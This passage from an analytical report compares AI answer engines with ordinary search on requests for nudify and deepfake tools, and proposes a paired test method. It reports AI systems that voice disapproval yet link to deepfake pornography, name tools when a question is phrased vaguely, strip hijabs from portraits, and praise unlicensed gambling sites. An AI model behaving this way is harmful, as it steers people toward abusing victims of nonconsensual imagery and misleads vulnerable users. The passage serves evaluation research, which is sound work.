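Gibson's test is a single short run by a company that profits when AI developers worry about safety. Because she does not name the chatbots, nobody can match her results to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini or Grok. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to name any of these five and measure how it handles deepfake requests when used as a search tool. Common Sense Media's test of Google Search did not include the stand-alone Gemini chatbot.

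Academic research does little to fill the gap. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six examined the companion chatbot Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

Tests of image-making cannot replace tests of search, because a chatbot that refuses to undress a woman in a picture may still tell the user which app will do it. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes a Guardian experiment in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses.

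When NBC News ran its celebrity searches in January 2024, it also tested Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant built into Bing. Copilot called the use of deepfakes unethical and said it would not show deepfake pornography, but then listed several links that led to such material, according to Windows Central's *Google and Bing under fire for promoting nonconsensual deepfake porn*. Chatbot C did much the same more than two years later. Microsoft has changed both its models and Bing's ranking since the NBC News test, so the test is not evidence of how Copilot behaves today.

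### Passing on, adding and refusing

An AI answer engine can treat the harmful pages it retrieves in three ways, and whether AI search inherits the failures of ordinary search depends on which one it uses.

An AI answer can pass on links to the material from search results. Copilot did this in a 2024 reply, with a sentence of disapproval above the links. The disapproval may have put some people off, but anyone who wanted the material could still reach it in one click, so Copilot repeated the failure of Bing's own results.

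An AI answer can also select, compare and explain the tools, which a newcomer would otherwise have to do alone from a results page with, say, eight nudify sites. Google's features ranked deepfake software and set out the steps. If the AI drew on an existing list of "the best apps", it saved the reader a click and presented the list as Google's own answer.

Summaries can also add praise that readers might mistake for independent advice. In another field, online gambling, Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reports that chatbots recommended sites without a European licence in three quarters of their replies and called some of them "secure and fast". A list of links might have led to the same sites, but without the praise.

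An AI answer engine can refuse where a search results page would show the tools. In Gibson's test, chatbots A and B refused when she asked directly about nudify tools. Internet Matters, by contrast, found up to nine nudify sites among Google's first ten results for one phrase in November 2025. The refusals are the best sign that AI search can reduce the harm, but they come from one question asked once.

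A refusal helps more when the user sees no other results. A chatbot that refuses shows no results page, so the user has to go elsewhere. AI Overview appears above the ordinary results, so if it writes nothing, the user still sees the same links, including harmful ones that Google has failed to demote. AI Overview can improve on ordinary search only if its text draws people away from those links, for example by explaining the law. When victims got only links from AI Overview, they were no worse off than with ordinary search, but they missed the help a good answer could have given.

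Google can keep some kinds of page out of its AI answers. In the study of Reddit titles, 190 searches based on adult posts produced an AI Overview, and none of the overviews cited adult content. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably below 2%. But adult posts on Reddit are easy to exclude because Reddit labels them, and nudify sites and lists that recommend them have no such labels. The study recorded only the AI Overviews, so it does not show whether adult posts appeared in the links below them.

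Frequent refusals can outweigh a more persuasive answer, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fraction b of people who see an ordinary results page go on to use a nudify tool. An AI product that replaces the results page refuses a fraction r of the time, and when it does answer, a fraction a of its readers go on to use a tool. The AI product sends more people to the tools when

(1 − r)a > b.

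If b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, the AI product does more harm than ordinary search when it refuses less than half the time, and less harm when it refuses more often. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of a or b. The formula also assumes that people who get a refusal give up, but some would turn to an ordinary search engine.

### A paired test

Even a careful count of an AI product's failures cannot show whether it is better or worse than ordinary search unless ordinary search is tested on the same queries. Common Sense Media criticised Google's features because 29% of the sources they cited came from platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared AI Overview's sources with the first page of results for the same queries. On technology, 20% of the AI sources were user-generated, against 53% of the ordinary ones,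 and the AI share was lower in all 12 categories with available figures. The 29% might therefore be an improvement on ordinary search. For advice on deepfakes, AI answers could likewise cite a smaller share of user-generated sources than ordinary search, or a larger one.

A paired test would settle this by running the same query through the AI system and the search engine on the same day and grading both outputs by the same rules. Google's AI Overview is the easiest to test, because one page contains both the answer and the ordinary results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy, comparing AI Overviews with featured snippets, the short extracts Google displays from web pages. The two contradicted each other in 33% of cases where both appeared. AI Mode would need a second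 session with the same account, location and filter. Researchers could pair Copilot with Bing, and a chatbot with no results page of its own with Google.

The queries should include requests for tools, general questions about deepfakes, searches for the names of volunteers, and messages from people who say they are victims. AI answers may do better than ordinary search on the first group and worse on the second, since the chatbots in Gibson's test refused the most explicit question but named tools in reply to vaguer ones. An average over all four groups could hide this difference. Each group also needs several phrasings, because Google's results in the Internet Matters audit varied widely between phrases. Researchers should keep the wording private so that nobody can use it as a guide.

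The test should also repeat each query. If an AI product names a tool in 30% of its replies to a question, a single run will miss this 70% of the time, while ten runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The test should include sequences of questions, as Common Sense Media and Gibson did, and enter the same sequences into ordinary search.

The grading scheme can change the result as much as the choice of queries. In their study of malicious websites, Luo and colleagues sorted AI answers into four levels. Of ChatGPT's 100 responses to keyword queries, 12 cited a harmful address in the text without a warning, 9 cited one with a warning, 40 had one only in the list of sources, and 39 had none. ChatGPT's failure rate is 12% if only unwarned citations in the text count as failures, and 61% if any harmful address does.

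A grading scheme for deepfakes would need further levels for answers that name a tool without linking to it and for answers that explain how to use one. It should also record whether victims got a working helpline in their own country. Graders could work from plain lists of the names and links in each output, so they would not know which system produced it. They would have to grade the AI's written explanations separately, because a search results page has no equivalent.

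Suppose researchers ran 200 queries and recorded whether each output named or linked to a nudify tool. The results might look like this.

| | AI answer includes a tool | AI answer includes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Results page includes a tool** | 60 queries: AI inherits the failure | 40 queries: AI reduces it |
| **Results page includes none** | 10 queries: AI introduces a failure | 90 queries: both are clean |

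In this invented example, ordinary search fails on 100 queries and the AI product on 70. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two systems were equally likely to fail, the 50 queries on which only one of them fails would split 40 to 10 or more unevenly only about once in 40,000 tests. The table would also identify the ten queries on which only the AI product fails, which the totals don't show. The researchers would then need to look more closely at the 60 queries on which both fail, since an answer that recommends one tool and explains it could do more harm than a page that lists five.

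Nobody appears to have published a paired test of AI answers and search results on deepfake requests. The two studies that paired AI Overview with other parts of Google's results page covered other subjects, and Luo and colleagues' comparison with Google and Bing was about malicious websites. NBC's 2024 investigation looked at both Bing and Copilot but did not grade them systematically. Ofcom plans to run queries on search and AI services, which could supply the data if the queries include deepfake requests and Ofcom publishes the results side by side.

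Outside researchers would have trouble keeping their accounts open. Google deactivated many of Common Sense Media's test accounts for breaking its content policy. Closing accounts may protect real children, but it can bias a test because the accounts used to ask the most worrying questions are likely to be closed first. Google offers independent evaluators a test environment, but Common Sense Media warns that a product may behave differently there. Google would not have these problems, because it already produces both outputs whenever an AI Overview appears.
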